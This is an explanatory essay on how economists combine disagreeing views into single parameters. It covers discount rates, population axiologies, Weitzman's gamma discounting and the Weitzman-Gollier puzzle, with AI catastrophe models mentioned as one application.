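# Combining ethical disagreement into single parameters: gamma discounting, moral uncertainty and AI catastrophe models

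## What are discount rates and population views, and why do experts disagree about them?

Economists who compare policies with distant effects have to decide how much a later benefit counts against a benefit today. They express this as a discount rate, the yearly percentage at which the weight of a future benefit falls. If a policy changes how many people will ever live, they also have to decide how to value lives that may never begin. A population axiology is a theory that settles this by ranking outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Experts disagree about both discount rates and population axiologies, so some have looked for ways to work with the disagreement without resolving it. Gamma discounting, which the economist Martin Weitzman published in 2001, averages the discounting implied by many experts' opinions. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty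 about which moral theory is right, weight rival theories by how probable each seems. Both methods give modellers a single value, which they can use in models of catastrophes, including AI catastrophes.

Small differences in the discount rate have large effects on the present value of distant benefits. A discount factor is the weight given today to one unit of benefit at a later date. At a constant rate r, it equals e^(-rt) after t years. At 1% a year, £1 arriving in 100 years is worth about 37p now. At 5%, it is worth about two-thirds of a penny, or about 55 times less. Over 200 years, the same two rates give values that differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. If a government could spend £10 today to prevent £100 of damage a century from now, the spending would be worthwhile at 1%, which values the damage at £37 today, but not at 5%, which values it at 67p.

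### The Ramsey rule

Most of the argument about the right rate runs through a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who wrote on optimal saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on consumption, meaning goods and money. δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the rate at which well-being itself counts for less just because it comes later. g is the growth rate of average consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much; if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. So ηg is the part of the discount rate that comes from expecting later people to be better off. If they turn out poorer, g is negative and ηg lowers r, possibly below zero.

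Mintz-Woo (2021), in *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, gives the usual ranges as 0 to 1.5% for δ, 0.5 to 4 for η and 1 to 3% for g. The lowest values combine to give a discount rate of 0.5%, and the highest give 13.5%. The present value of a benefit a century away differs by a factor of more than 400,000 between those two rates. Published rates fall well inside these extremes. The five that Greaves tabulates in *Discounting for climate change* range from 1.4% to 6%.

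Future growth is an empirical question that enough economic data could in principle settle, as Mintz-Woo points out, but δ and η are value judgements. Someone who knew the whole economic future could still wonder how much a child born in 2150 ought to count. Evidence about behaviour has some bearing on η, though the value a government acts on isn't necessarily the right one. Greaves reports one estimate that British tax policy implied an η of 1.97 in 1973–4, and another of 1.3 to 1.4 for the late 1990s.

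### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the British government published a review of the economics of climate change led by the economist Nicholas Stern. Stern called for strong action at once, at a cost of about 1% of world output a year. William Nordhaus of Yale, who had built an economic model of the climate called DICE, favoured a "climate-policy ramp", with modest cuts in emissions at first and much sharper ones later.

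Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. He accepted the ethical case for zero pure time preference, and his 0.1% is instead a yearly chance that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to climate. Nordhaus's δ varied from one version of his model to the next. Stern's team took a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 as the critics' case, which with 2% growth gives a discount rate of 5.5%. At these rates, £1 of climate damage in 100 years is worth about 25p today for Stern and less than half a penny for Nordhaus.

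Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, tested how much of the disagreement came from the discounting parameters by changing them one at a time. With his own settings of the time, a δ that began at 3% and an η of 1, DICE gave an optimal carbon price of $17.12 a ton for 2005. Lowering only δ, to 0.1%, raised the price to $159. When he kept the low δ but raised η to 2.25, so that the model again matched observed returns on capital, the price fell back to $19.55. A low δ raises the price sharply only when η is also low, and Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, criticized the combination. Dasgupta (2006), who had no objection to the review's general ethical framework, also concluded that its call for strong action came more from Stern and his colleagues' views on fairness between generations than from new climate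 facts.

Stern's team thought this left out the treatment of risk. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Dietz, Anderson and colleagues (2007) estimated the cost of unchecked climate change as a permanent loss of consumption per person. With the critics' δ and η, and a single best guess for every uncertain quantity in the climate model, the loss was 0.6%. Switching to Stern's δ and η raised it to 3.5%. Keeping the critics' values but including the full range of climate risks raised it only to 1.1%. Both changes together raised it to 10.9%. So the value judgements multiply the estimate by six to ten, and the treatment of risk multiplies it by two or three. Most of the gap comes from discounting, but Greaves's "almost entirely" is a little strong, because changing the discounting alone raises the critics' figure to only about a third of Stern's.

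The argument for setting δ to zero is impartiality, since a headache is equally bad whichever year it happens in. Dietz and colleagues point out that with a δ of 2%, someone born in 1972 counts twice as much as someone born in 2007.

Defenders of a positive δ can accept that later suffering is just as bad. Some hold that morality permits people to favour those close to them, including their own generation. Others argue that a δ of zero demands too much. Greaves cites a calculation by the economist Kenneth Arrow that, on plausible-looking assumptions, it would require the present generation to save over two-thirds of its income for the benefit of people who will probably be richer. Choosing a higher η or assuming faster technical progress would also avoid this result. Nordhaus gives a similar example, in which a quirk of the climate will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. By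 the review's method, it would be worth paying some $7 trillion today, about 15% of a year's world consumption, to remove it.

Experts also disagree about who should choose the discount rate. On the descriptive approach, a democratic government should use market rates, because they reflect how people already trade the present against the future when they save and borrow. Opponents reply that people not yet born do not save or borrow today. Markets also do not provide a single rate. Dietz and colleagues found real yields of around 0.5% on 50-year British government bonds, while some investments returned 15 or 20% over shorter periods.

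η is no easier. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 25 times as much to someone with a fifth of the income, so it would be an improvement to take a dollar from the richer person even if 96% of it vanished on the way. Dietz and colleagues did not find that credible, and preferred values between 1 and 1.5. The trouble is partly that one number has to do several jobs. In the standard model η fixes the attitude to inequality between generations, to inequality among people living at the same time and to risk, and a person might reasonably care a great deal about one of these and little about another.

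### Population views

The standard framework takes the number of people at each date as given, and Greaves notes that using it involves no commitment about how to compare populations of different sizes. Evaluating human extinction requires such a comparison, so the framework alone can't be used to assess what is lost if there are no later generations.

Greaves and Ord set out the main population views in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*. In a hypothetical case, ten people are alive today. If all goes well, each has a lifetime well-being of 50, and 90 more people live later with a well-being of 60 each. A catastrophe would cut the ten lives short, reducing each person's lifetime well-being to 30, and the 90 would never exist.

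| View | What it adds up | Humanity continues | Catastrophe | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | everyone's well-being | 5,900 | 300 | 5,600 |
| Average | well-being per person | 59 | 30 | 29 |
| Critical-level (level set at 20) | each person's well-being minus 20 | 3,900 | 100 | 3,800 |
| Person-affecting | well-being of those who exist already, or will exist whatever is done | 500 | 300 | 200 |

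The average view's loss of 29 and the total view's loss of 5,600 are in different units, so they can't be compared directly, but we can compare how each loss responds when the future changes. With 900 later people instead of 90, the loss under the total view grows almost tenfold, to 54,200. Under the average view it rises only to just under 30, and under the person-affecting view it stays at 200, because only the ten living people count. If the 90 later people would live at 25 rather than 60, the catastrophe counts as a slight improvement under the average view, because their lives would have lowered the average to 27.5. It also counts as an improvement under a critical-level view with the level set at 30, but it is still a heavy loss under the total view.

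Person-affecting views come in two main versions. Presentists leave out everyone not yet born, while necessitarians include future people who will exist whichever option is chosen. The two agree in the example, but they disagree about a policy that harms later people without changing who is born, because presentists don't count that harm.

Each view has an implication that many people find hard to accept. The total view implies that a trillion people with lives barely worth living, at a well-being of 1, make a better world than ten billion people flourishing at 90. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. A critical-level view with a positive level implies that creating someone whose life is good but below that level makes the world worse. Greaves and Ord cite a series of impossibility theorems showing that any axiology that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion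 must have some other counterintuitive implication, such as ranking the addition of miserable people above the addition of happy ones. People who know all these arguments can still disagree about which implication is the least bad.

### Why a catastrophe model needs both

A model of AI catastrophe compares what people gain from faster progress with the chance that it kills everyone. η determines how much good the extra consumption does, δ determines how much later well-being counts, and the population view determines whether it is a loss if future generations never exist. A single discount rate cannot replace these inputs, because the Ramsey rule holds only for small changes to an expected path of growth. Dietz and colleagues objected that even climate change is too large for the rule, and Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, later blamed errors in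 the discounting debate partly on inattention to the size of the possible damage. Extinction is a larger change still, so the modeller has to work from the underlying sum of well-being and choose each input there.

The discount rate and the population view also interact. If the 90 later people in the example live 200 years from now, at their original well-being of 60, the total view weighs their 5,400 units of well-being at about 4,420 today with Stern's δ of 0.1%, and at about 270 with a δ of 1.5%. Adding the 200 that the living lose gives a total loss of roughly 4,620 at the lower rate and 470 at the higher one. A person-affecting modeller who does no discounting gets 200. The modeller who discounts at 1.5% believes that future people count, but gets a result much closer to that of the person-affecting modeller than to that of someone who holds the total view and discounts at 0.1%. Stern's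 0.1% also stands for a risk of extinction, which a catastrophe model may already contain, so using it there could count that risk twice.

In *Choosing the Future* (2021), Millner and Heal doubt that some of these disagreements about values will ever end, and propose ways to combine the rival theories. The alternative is to run the model on every view and publish the spread, which can leave a policymaker with answers that differ by a factor of ten or a thousand. Can a modeller justifiably replace that spread with one combined value, as Weitzman did with the discount rates of 2,160 economists?

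## How does gamma discounting turn many opinions into one declining rate?

Gamma discounting grew out of an argument that Weitzman had published three years earlier in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). At a constant discount rate of 4%, a disaster 400 years away counts for about 1/55 as much as the same disaster 300 years away, yet hardly anyone feels so differently about the two dates. Weitzman thought that uncertainty about the rate would remove much of this problem. He treated the discount rate as the return that investments will earn, which nobody can know a century ahead. By then, a technology no one has yet imagined may have made investment hugely productive, or productivity may have stalled in a crowded, polluted world.

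His method was to list the possible futures, give each a probability and a discount rate, work out each future's discount factor for a given date, and average the factors. The averaged factor is the expected value today of an extra pound at that date, provided the project is small compared with the economy and its payoff doesn't depend on which future comes about. The combined discount rate is the yearly rate at which the averaged factor falls.

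OXERA's *A Social Time Preference Rate for Use in Long-Term Discounting* (2002), a consultancy's report for the British government, works through a case with ten equally likely rates, from 1% to 10%. The average rate is 5.5%, but the combined rate is 4.73% in year 10, 2.54% in year 50, 1.61% in year 100 and 1.01% in year 500. A pound in year 100 is worth 37p today if the rate is 1%, 14p if it is 2%, 5p if it is 3%, and 2p or less at each of the other seven rates. The 1% rate has a tenth of the probability but accounts for over 60% of the average discount factor in year 100 and 86% in year 200.

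Weitzman proved that the combined rate always ends up at the lowest rate on the list. At any date it is a weighted average of the listed rates, and the weight on each is proportional to its probability times its discount factor. Take the lowest rate, r₁, with probability p₁, and any higher rate, r₂, with probability p₂. The weight on the higher rate, divided by the weight on the lower, is

(p₂/p₁) e^(−(r₂ − r₁)t)

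This shrinks towards zero as t grows, however likely the higher rate was to begin with.

The proof assumes that rates persist. Cropper, Freeman and colleagues point out in *Declining Discount Rates* that the combined rate would not decline if chance set the rate afresh every year. Suppose a coin toss decides between 1% and 7%. With a new toss each year, the combined rate is 3.96% at every date. If a single toss sets the rate permanently, the combined rate over the whole period is 3.96% for one year, 1.69% for 100 years and 1.17% for 400 years.

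### Averaging factors instead of rates

The decline comes from the shape of the discount factor. Suppose one expert favours 1% and another 7%, so that their average is 4%. A pound in 100 years is worth 36.8p to the first expert and 0.1p to the second, and the average of those values is 18.4p. At 4% it would be worth only 1.8p. The patient expert raises the average value much more than the impatient one lowers it, because going from 4% down to 1% adds 35p, while going from 4% up to 7% removes less than 2p.

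This result is an instance of Jensen's inequality. If a curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out, the average of its values at several points is higher than its value at the average point. The discount factor, plotted against the discount rate, is such a curve, and the gap between the two ways of averaging grows as the date moves further away.

The size of the gap also depends on how far apart the opinions are. In *Positively gamma discounting*, Freeman and Groom (2014) compare two pairs of experts, with rates averaging 4% in each pair. The table gives each pair's effective rate, which is the constant rate that would reproduce the pair's averaged discount factor.

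| Years ahead | Experts at 3% and 5% | Experts at 1% and 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 30 | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 3.2% | 1.2% |

The first pair values a pound in 100 years at 2.8p and the second pair at 18.4p, although the pairs differ only in how widely their members disagree. If the second pair talked it over and both settled on 4%, their valuation would fall by nine-tenths, even though their average opinion hadn't changed.

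### The survey

In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) applied the same averaging to economists' opinions. He emailed economists with PhDs, asking them to consider everything relevant and name the real interest rate they thought should be used to discount the expected benefits and costs of projects to limit the effects of climate change. He invited them to answer with a "gut feeling". According to *The Rate of Discount for Public Investments*, a chapter in a public finance textbook, many were reluctant to name a single rate, but most did after Weitzman persisted.

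Weitzman collected 2,160 answers from 48 countries, ranging from −3% to 27%. *Online appendix to Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives the mean as 3.96%, the median as 3%, the most common answer as 2% and the standard deviation as 2.94%. The great majority of answers lay between 1% and 6%, and only three were negative. The mean exceeds the median because a minority of economists gave very high rates.

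Weitzman noticed that the answers followed a gamma distribution quite closely. Gamma distributions start at zero and have a long tail to the right, usually after rising to a single peak. They also make the averaging easy to do exactly.

### The gamma calculation

Write x for an economist's preferred discount rate. Under a gamma distribution, the relative frequency of each rate is

f(x) = [β^α / Γ(α)] x^(α−1) e^(−βx)

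Here α controls the shape of the curve, β controls how fast the right-hand tail shrinks, and the constant Γ(α) makes the frequencies add up to 1. The mean is α/β and the variance, the square of the standard deviation, is α/β².

An economist who favours the rate x gives a pound in year t the discount factor e^(−xt). To average over all the economists, multiply each factor by the frequency of that opinion and add up:

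A(t) = ∫ e^(−xt) f(x) dx, for x from 0 to infinity

The two exponential terms, e^(−xt) and e^(−βx), combine into e^(−(β+t)x). What remains under the integral has the same form as before, with β + t in place of β. Since the frequencies in any gamma distribution add up to 1, the integral of x^(α−1) e^(−(β+t)x) must equal Γ(α)/(β+t)^α. The Γ(α) terms cancel, leaving

A(t) = (β / (β+t))^α

Now write μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation of the economists' answers. Then α = μ²/σ² and β = μ/σ², so the averaged discount factor is

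A(t) = (1 + tσ²/μ)^(−μ²/σ²)

The speed at which this factor is falling, as a proportion of its own size, is the combined discount rate in year t:

R(t) = −A′(t)/A(t) = μ / (1 + tσ²/μ)

At t = 0 the rate equals the mean opinion, μ. If all the economists agreed, σ would be zero and the rate would stay at μ. With any disagreement, the rate declines towards zero, even though every economist in the survey named a constant rate. It reaches half its starting value after μ/σ² years, which is about 46 years with Weitzman's figures.

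### Instantaneous and effective rates

R(t) is the instantaneous rate, the one that applies between year t and the year just before it. Some economists call it the marginal or forward rate. The effective rate covers the whole period from now to year t, so it is an average of all the instantaneous rates along the way:

−ln A(t) / t = (μ²/σ²) ln(1 + tσ²/μ) / t

Because the instantaneous rate keeps falling, the effective rate is always higher. Weitzman's mean and standard deviation give the following values.

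| Years ahead | Instantaneous rate | Effective rate | £1 is worth today | £1 at a constant 3.96% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.88% | 3.92% | 96.2p | 96.1p |
| 30 | 2.39% | 3.05% | 40.1p | 30.5p |
| 100 | 1.24% | 2.10% | 12.2p | 1.9p |
| 400 | 0.41% | 1.03% | 1.6p | 0.00001p |

Published figures mix marginal and effective rates, which can make compatible results look contradictory. Weitzman recommended a rate of 4% for years 1 to 5, 3% for years 6 to 25, 2% for years 26 to 75, 1% for years 76 to 300 and 0% after that. OXERA labels these marginal rates, so to value a pound in year 100, an analyst applies 4% for five years, 3% for twenty, 2% for fifty and 1% for the last twenty-five. This gives an effective rate of 2.05% and a value of 12.9p. Applying the 1% rate for year 100 to the whole century would give 37p, nearly three times the correct value.

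Freeman and Groom refitted the gamma distribution to the positive answers and report effective rates of 4.00%, 3.29%, 2.41% and 1.27% at 1, 30, 100 and 400 years. The instantaneous rate at 400 years in their refit is only 0.55%, which is closer to Weitzman's 0%. The two fits also differ because Freeman and Groom used maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed answers most probable. Their curve has a standard deviation of about 2.5%, compared with 2.94% in the raw answers. Under their curve, a pound in 100 years is worth 9.0p, about a quarter less than the 12.2p in the table.

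Weitzman's stepped schedule ends at 0% because of rounding. His formula still gives about 0.5% in year 300, and its rate never reaches zero. The rounding hardly affects the value of a project with a fixed lifetime, but it greatly changes the value of benefits that never end. A benefit of £1 a year for ever is worth about £25 today at a constant 3.96% and about £56 with the gamma formula. With the stepped schedule its value is infinite, because every year after the 300th adds the same 1.7p.

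Even the exact formula gives an infinite total if the standard deviation of the opinions is as large as their mean. In *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, Brody and Hughston (2018) work out the case where the two are equal. The averaged factor is then 1/(1 + μt), which falls too slowly for the sum over all future years to be finite. In Weitzman's survey the standard deviation is about three-quarters of the mean.

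For climate policy, the gamma curve approximates Weitzman's survey answers well. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, estimated the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon, in today's money. A constant rate equal to the survey mean gave $27.3, the gamma formula gave $46.5, and averaging over the survey answers directly gave $44.2.

At very long horizons the instantaneous rate is roughly (μ²/σ²)/t, so a survey with a lower mean can produce a higher long-run rate if its standard deviation is small enough relative to that mean. Drupp and colleagues later surveyed economists who had published on discounting, and found a mean of 2.27% and a standard deviation of 1.62%. With those figures, the gamma formula gives a starting rate 1.7 percentage points below Weitzman's. By year 200 the instantaneous rate is 0.69% for Drupp's survey and 0.74% for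 Weitzman's, and after about 450 years Drupp's is higher.

### Why the most patient opinion decides

Weitzman's proof about possible futures also applies to economists' opinions if the share of economists who hold each opinion replaces its probability. Suppose that 2,159 economists favour 4% and one favours 1%. The lone economist makes little difference for the first two centuries, but the 1% answer supplies half of the averaged discount factor after about 256 years and nearly 99% by year 400. The number of economists who favour 4% affects only how soon this happens, and not by much. If the patient economist were one of 4,320 instead, the 1% answer would reach half of the averaged factor just 23 years later.

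Dong and colleagues call this the "dictatorship of the patient", a phrase they borrow from the economist Paul Milgrom. They estimated time preferences for 79,273 people in 76 countries, using the Ramsey rule with a separate δ and η for each person, and found an effect that was strong but well short of the mathematical limit. Average preferences implied a carbon cost of $5.4 a tonne. When they instead calculated a cost from each person's own preferences, the average was $30.5 and the median was only $7. About three-quarters of the sample would have chosen a figure below $30.5.

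Dong and colleagues defend the method by saying that people with high discount rates have almost no interest in the distant future, so it is reasonable for those who do care about it to have more say. But an economist who answers 7% does have a view about 2125, which is that benefits then justify very little spending now. Averaging with a colleague who answers 1% replaces that economist's valuation of 0.1p with one about 200 times as high.

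A single extreme answer can also make the averaged discount factor eventually rise, rather than just fall more slowly. Weitzman's gamma curve begins at zero, so it leaves out the three negative answers, and the far-future result depends on that omission. At −3%, a pound in 200 years is worth £403 today. One economist in 2,160 with that opinion would add 18.7p to the average, about four times the 4.7p that the gamma formula gives for the whole group. Before year 260 the averaged factor would pass 1, and a pound of damage then would count for more than a pound of damage today.

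The combined rate falls toward the lowest individual rate only if each person discounts at a constant rate. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2017) considers people who discount hyperbolically, with a factor of 1/(1 + ht), where h is the person's hyperbolic rate. This factor falls more and more slowly, so impatient people's valuations never become negligible compared with patient people's. With equal numbers of people at hyperbolic rates of 1%, 2% and 3%, the combined hyperbolic rate settles at about 1.64%, and the most patient third supplies only 55% of the averaged factor in the far future. Weitzman asked for a single rate, so we can't tell from his survey how many of the economists would have preferred to discount hyperbolically.

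### Adoption and justification

Britain adopted a declining schedule in 2003, and France drew one up in 2005. Cropper and colleagues report that Norway and Denmark have also adopted declining rates. The British schedule takes its rate of decline from a statistical model of American government bond yields, and the French one loosely reflects uncertainty about economic growth, so neither uses Weitzman's survey.

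The method's weakest part is its reason for averaging discount factors. Freeman and Groom remark that Weitzman proposed it "without fully explaining his rationale". In his 1998 argument, the average was an expected value over possible futures, only one of which will happen. To apply it to a survey, he had to treat each economist's answer as a draw from the distribution of possible correct rates, so that the share of economists who say 2% becomes the probability that 2% is right. This is reasonable if the economists were all estimating the same unknown quantity, but much less so if they were stating their own values. Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, concluded that no social preference within the standard framework of discounted expected utility supports the rule in general.

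Different ways of combining the same answers give quite different results. Using the average discount rate, 3.96%, makes a pound in 100 years worth 1.9p today. Using the median answer of 3%, which a majority vote might select, makes it worth 5p, and averaging the discount factors, as gamma discounting does, makes it worth 12.2p. An economist who accepts expected values must still choose the date at which to measure them. Averaging in the money of the project's end date, instead of today's, makes the combined rate rise with time.

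## Why does averaging future values give the opposite answer?

Weitzman valued every project in today's money. Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, kept the rest of the argument but valued projects in the money of the year they pay off. The combined rate then rises with the horizon toward the highest rate on the list, whereas Weitzman's falls toward the lowest. Economists call this the Weitzman-Gollier puzzle.

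Suppose that capital will earn either 1% or 7% a year for the next century, with equal odds, and that a government can spend £1 now on a project that makes one certain payment in year 100. The project's expected net present value is the payment's average value in today's money, minus the £1 cost. A pound in year 100 is worth 18.4p today on average, as it was with the two experts who favoured these rates, so the project is worthwhile if it pays at least £5.42. Its expected net future value is the payment minus the average amount the £1 would have grown to in the capital market by year 100. The £1 would have grown to £2.72 at 1% and £1,097 at 7%, or £550 on average, so by this measure the project has to pay at least £550. The table also shows the result of averaging the rates themselves.

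| Quantity averaged | Effective rate over 100 years | Value today of £1 in year 100 | Payment needed to justify spending £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factors (present value) | 1.7% | 18.4p | £5.42 |
| Rates | 4.0% | 1.8p | £54.60 |
| Growth factors (future value) | 6.3% | 0.18p | £550 |

A project that pays £50 is worth nine times its cost by the present-value method and less than a tenth of its cost by the future-value method.

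If the rate were certain, the two methods would agree, because dividing by a growth factor is the same as multiplying by a discount factor. They come apart under uncertainty because the average of several reciprocals is not the reciprocal of their average. If the rate rᵢ has probability pᵢ, Weitzman's and Gollier's effective rates are

R_W(t) = −(1/t) ln Σ pᵢ e^(−rᵢt)

R_G(t) = (1/t) ln Σ pᵢ e^(rᵢt)

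Both discount rates start at the average of 4%. Weitzman's then falls, while Gollier's rises to 5.2% after 30 years and 6.8% after 400, by which time the 1% case contributes almost nothing to the sum.

Gollier's example was a project with a guaranteed return of 1% a year for 200 years. Half the experts expect capital to earn 5% a year, and half expect it to earn nothing. A dollar in the project becomes about $7, while a dollar in the market either stays at $1 or becomes about $17,000. A planner who cares only about the average payoff would choose the market. Yet by Weitzman's method the project is worth over three times its cost, because a dollar in 200 years is worth a dollar today if capital earns nothing.

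The mathematics behind the puzzle was known earlier. Buchholz (2014), in *Discounting in an Uncertain World*, credits Pazner and Razin with first noticing the divergence, in 1975. Bond-pricing theorists found a version of it in 1981, when they discovered that several ways of stating that long-term rates reflect expected short-term rates contradict one another.

### Who carries the risk?

Gollier argued that the two averages give opposite answers because they put the risk on different generations. Neither criterion starts from anyone's preferences, and Gollier did not defend the future-value rule as correct. He wrote of himself and Weitzman, "I believe that we are both wrong".

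Buchholz separates two questions. The first is how much to invest today to have £1 on average in year 100. With the rates above, the answer is 0.18p, which grows to £2 if capital earns 7% but to only half a penny if it earns 1%, so people living in year 100 bear all the risk. The second is how much to invest, on average, to have £1 for certain in year 100. This requires the present generation to learn the rate first, then invest 36.8p if it is 1% or 0.1p if it is 7%, an average of 18.4p. The present generation then bears the risk, since its descendants receive £1 at either rate.

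Buchholz concludes that the right method depends on the decision. Gollier's method suits a government with a fixed sum to set aside. Weitzman's method suits a government that must choose between green technologies before it learns their costs, and then has to build enough to keep greenhouse gases below a fixed limit. Buchholz considers Gollier's situation more usual, since costs normally come before uncertain returns.

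This explains why the two numbers differ, but a government can often finance the same project either way. If it can borrow and lend freely, the source of the money shouldn't affect whether the project is worthwhile. Most of the other proposed resolutions are attempts to find a single answer that holds however the government pays.

### Choosing the evaluation date

Hepburn and Groom (2007), in *Gamma discounting and expected net future value*, traced the conflict to the date from which the planner values the project. Moving that date later raises the discount rate for a given payment, but for any fixed date, the rate is still lower for later payments.

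The example shows both effects. A payment in year 100 has an effective rate of 1.7% when valued from today, and 2.3% when valued from year 50, when it is only 50 years away. If the planner stays at year 50 but the payment moves to year 200, the rate drops to 1.5%.

On this account Weitzman and Gollier were both right, because they described different movements. But as Freeman (2009) objected in *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, the account doesn't determine the proper evaluation date. The choice matters a good deal. In year-50 money, the £1 project breaks even at a payment of £54.60, ten times the figure in today's money and a tenth of the figure in year-100 money. Hepburn and Groom also acknowledged that plans made this way can be inconsistent over time, so a government may later want to abandon a plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

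### Weighting pounds by the good they do

Both of the original averages treat a pound as equally valuable whether it goes to rich or poor people. This is hard to reconcile with an uncertain interest rate. If extra consumption always did the same amount of good, η would be zero and the Ramsey rule would reduce to r = δ, leaving no uncertainty about the interest rate.

In *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009), Gollier and Weitzman published a joint resolution. They consider one agent who must accept or reject a small project whose payoff is certain. Immediately after deciding, the agent learns what return capital will earn for ever and chooses the best spending plan for that return.

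Under the best plan, moving a pound from one year to another brings no gain. Write m₀ for the good that an extra pound does today and m_t for the good that it does in year t, after any pure time preference. If capital earns r, then

m₀ = m_t e^(rt)

The agent does not yet know r when deciding on the project, so both m₀ and m_t are uncertain. A project that costs £1 now and pays £Z in year t is worthwhile if

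Z × (expected value of m_t) ≥ expected value of m₀

The agent can use the condition for the best plan to rewrite this test in two ways. Replacing m_t gives an average of discount factors, with each possible return weighted by its probability times m₀. Replacing m₀ gives an average of growth factors, with each return weighted by its probability times m_t. Both averages come from the same inequality, so they must give the same discount rate.

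With returns of 1% and 7%, the simplest case is logarithmic utility (η = 1). The agent then spends the same amount today whatever capital will earn, so an extra pound today does equal good in both cases and the weights stay at one half each. By year 100, though, the agent is about 403 times as rich with a 7% return as with a 1% return, so an extra pound does only 1/403 as much good.

| | Capital earns 1% | Capital earns 7% | Weighted average |
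|---|---|---|---|
| £1 in year 100, in today's money | 36.8p (weight 50%) | 0.1p (weight 50%) | 18.4p |
| £1 today, in year-100 money | £2.72 (weight 99.753%) | £1,097 (weight 0.247%) | £5.42 |

Valuing each future pound at 18.4p today is the same test as requiring a future return of £5.42 for each pound spent now, and both correspond to a discount rate of 1.7% a year. The £1,097 that dominated Gollier's original average now has very little weight, because it arrives only when people are already extremely rich.

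Weitzman's unadjusted rule gives exactly the right answer here only because utility is logarithmic. Gollier (2009), in *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, works out the other cases. If η is above 1, people who learn that capital is very productive spend more today, so an extra pound today does less good in that case. If it does half as much good, the weights on today's pounds become two-thirds for the low return and one-third for the high return, the value of £1 in year 100 rises to 24.6p, and the rate falls to 1.4%. If η is below 1, people who learn that capital is very productive save more and spend less today. If an extra pound today then does twice as much good, the rate is 2.1%. In either case the rate falls to 1% in the very long run. As with Weitzman's original rule, the decline requires persistent shocks to the return.

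Buchholz calls the reweighting of probabilities rather ad hoc. Traeger (2012), in *What's the Rate?*, objects more sharply that weights which change with the date could support almost any discounting formula. This objection would be decisive if the weights could be chosen freely, but in this model the utility function and the possible returns determine them completely. The model's assumptions are easier to doubt, because they require us to learn the return on capital for the next few centuries shortly after approving a project such as a flood barrier, which won't happen.

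Freeman reached Weitzman's rule using a model in which the planner is indifferent to risk but prefers consumption to be even over time. Income can't be stored, so the interest rate is high only when people expect to be much richer later, when an extra pound adds little to their utility. Freeman proves that the present-value rule always identifies the projects that raise expected utility, while a planner using the future-value rule can reject some of them. With returns of 1% and 7%, the rejected projects are those that pay between £5.42 and £550.

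Freeman also argues that averaging future values makes investors expect more money the less they know. Two investors who put all their money in the same government bills will see their wealth grow identically. But if one is unsure of the return by one percentage point (measured as a standard deviation) and the other by two, then over 100 years the first overestimates the final sum by a factor of 1.6 on average, and the second by a factor of 7.4. This is a good reason to distrust the future-value average, but the average present value is inflated by the same factors. Freeman replies that uncertainty really does change what a future payment is worth today, and that step depends on the model of utility.

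Weitzman's formula is exact when today's consumption doesn't depend on the news about returns. In Freeman's model, today's consumption is fixed in advance, so log utility isn't necessary. In the joint paper, people can change today's consumption as soon as they learn the return, and they leave it unchanged only if they have log utility, so log utility is necessary for the formula to be exact.

### Uncertain growth and uncertain payoffs

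Traeger thinks the puzzle mixes two kinds of uncertainty. One is about how fast the whole economy will grow. Under this uncertainty, a guaranteed payment becomes more attractive the further away it is, because it might arrive when people are poor and need it badly. This makes the discount rate fall with time, which Traeger calls the Weitzman effect.

The other kind concerns what a particular project will pay. Suppose a public project will return either 1% or 7% a year, and its success does not depend on how rich people become. After 100 years it pays £550 on average for each pound spent, so a project with a guaranteed return would need to earn 6.3% a year to match it. Over 200 years it would need 6.7%. This rise in the required return is the Gollier effect. It would be a mistake to discount a guaranteed benefit at this rising rate, which is what a guaranteed project must earn to compete with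 a persistent gamble. Both effects make long-term projects more valuable than they would be without uncertainty, although one lowers a rate and the other raises one.

The Gollier effect disappears if the project's payoff is certain, which is the case Weitzman and Gollier originally discussed. It also disappears if the payoff moves exactly with the market return, because high payoffs then come when people are rich. It matters for public projects whose risks are mostly unrelated to the rest of the economy.

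### Szekeres's dissent

In *When should the distant future not be discounted at increasing discount rates?*, Szekeres (2015) rejects nearly all of this. On the textbook definition, the present value of a future sum is the amount that would grow into that sum if invested today. Weitzman's 18.4p grows into £101 on average, not £1. Only 0.18p is needed to produce £1 on average, so Szekeres concludes that Weitzman's averaged discount factor is the wrong formula and that discount rates should rise with the horizon. A planner who would pay 18.4p for a promise of £1 in year 100 is a "money pump", because someone else could sell such promises, invest the proceeds and keep a large average profit.

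The pump fails half the time. When capital earns 1%, the seller's 18.4p grows to just 50p, and the seller cannot deliver the promised pound. So 0.18p cannot buy a guaranteed pound.

Szekeres also denies that risk aversion can resolve the puzzle, because an investor's attitude to risk doesn't change what the market pays. Public projects are usually small compared with a government's budget, and Szekeres calculates that someone who stakes less than 1% of future consumption on an investment should almost ignore its risk. That calculation assumes the rest of their consumption is certain. It is uncertain in Gollier and Weitzman's model because the return on capital determines how rich everyone will be, so even a tiny investment pays most when people are already rich and need the money least.

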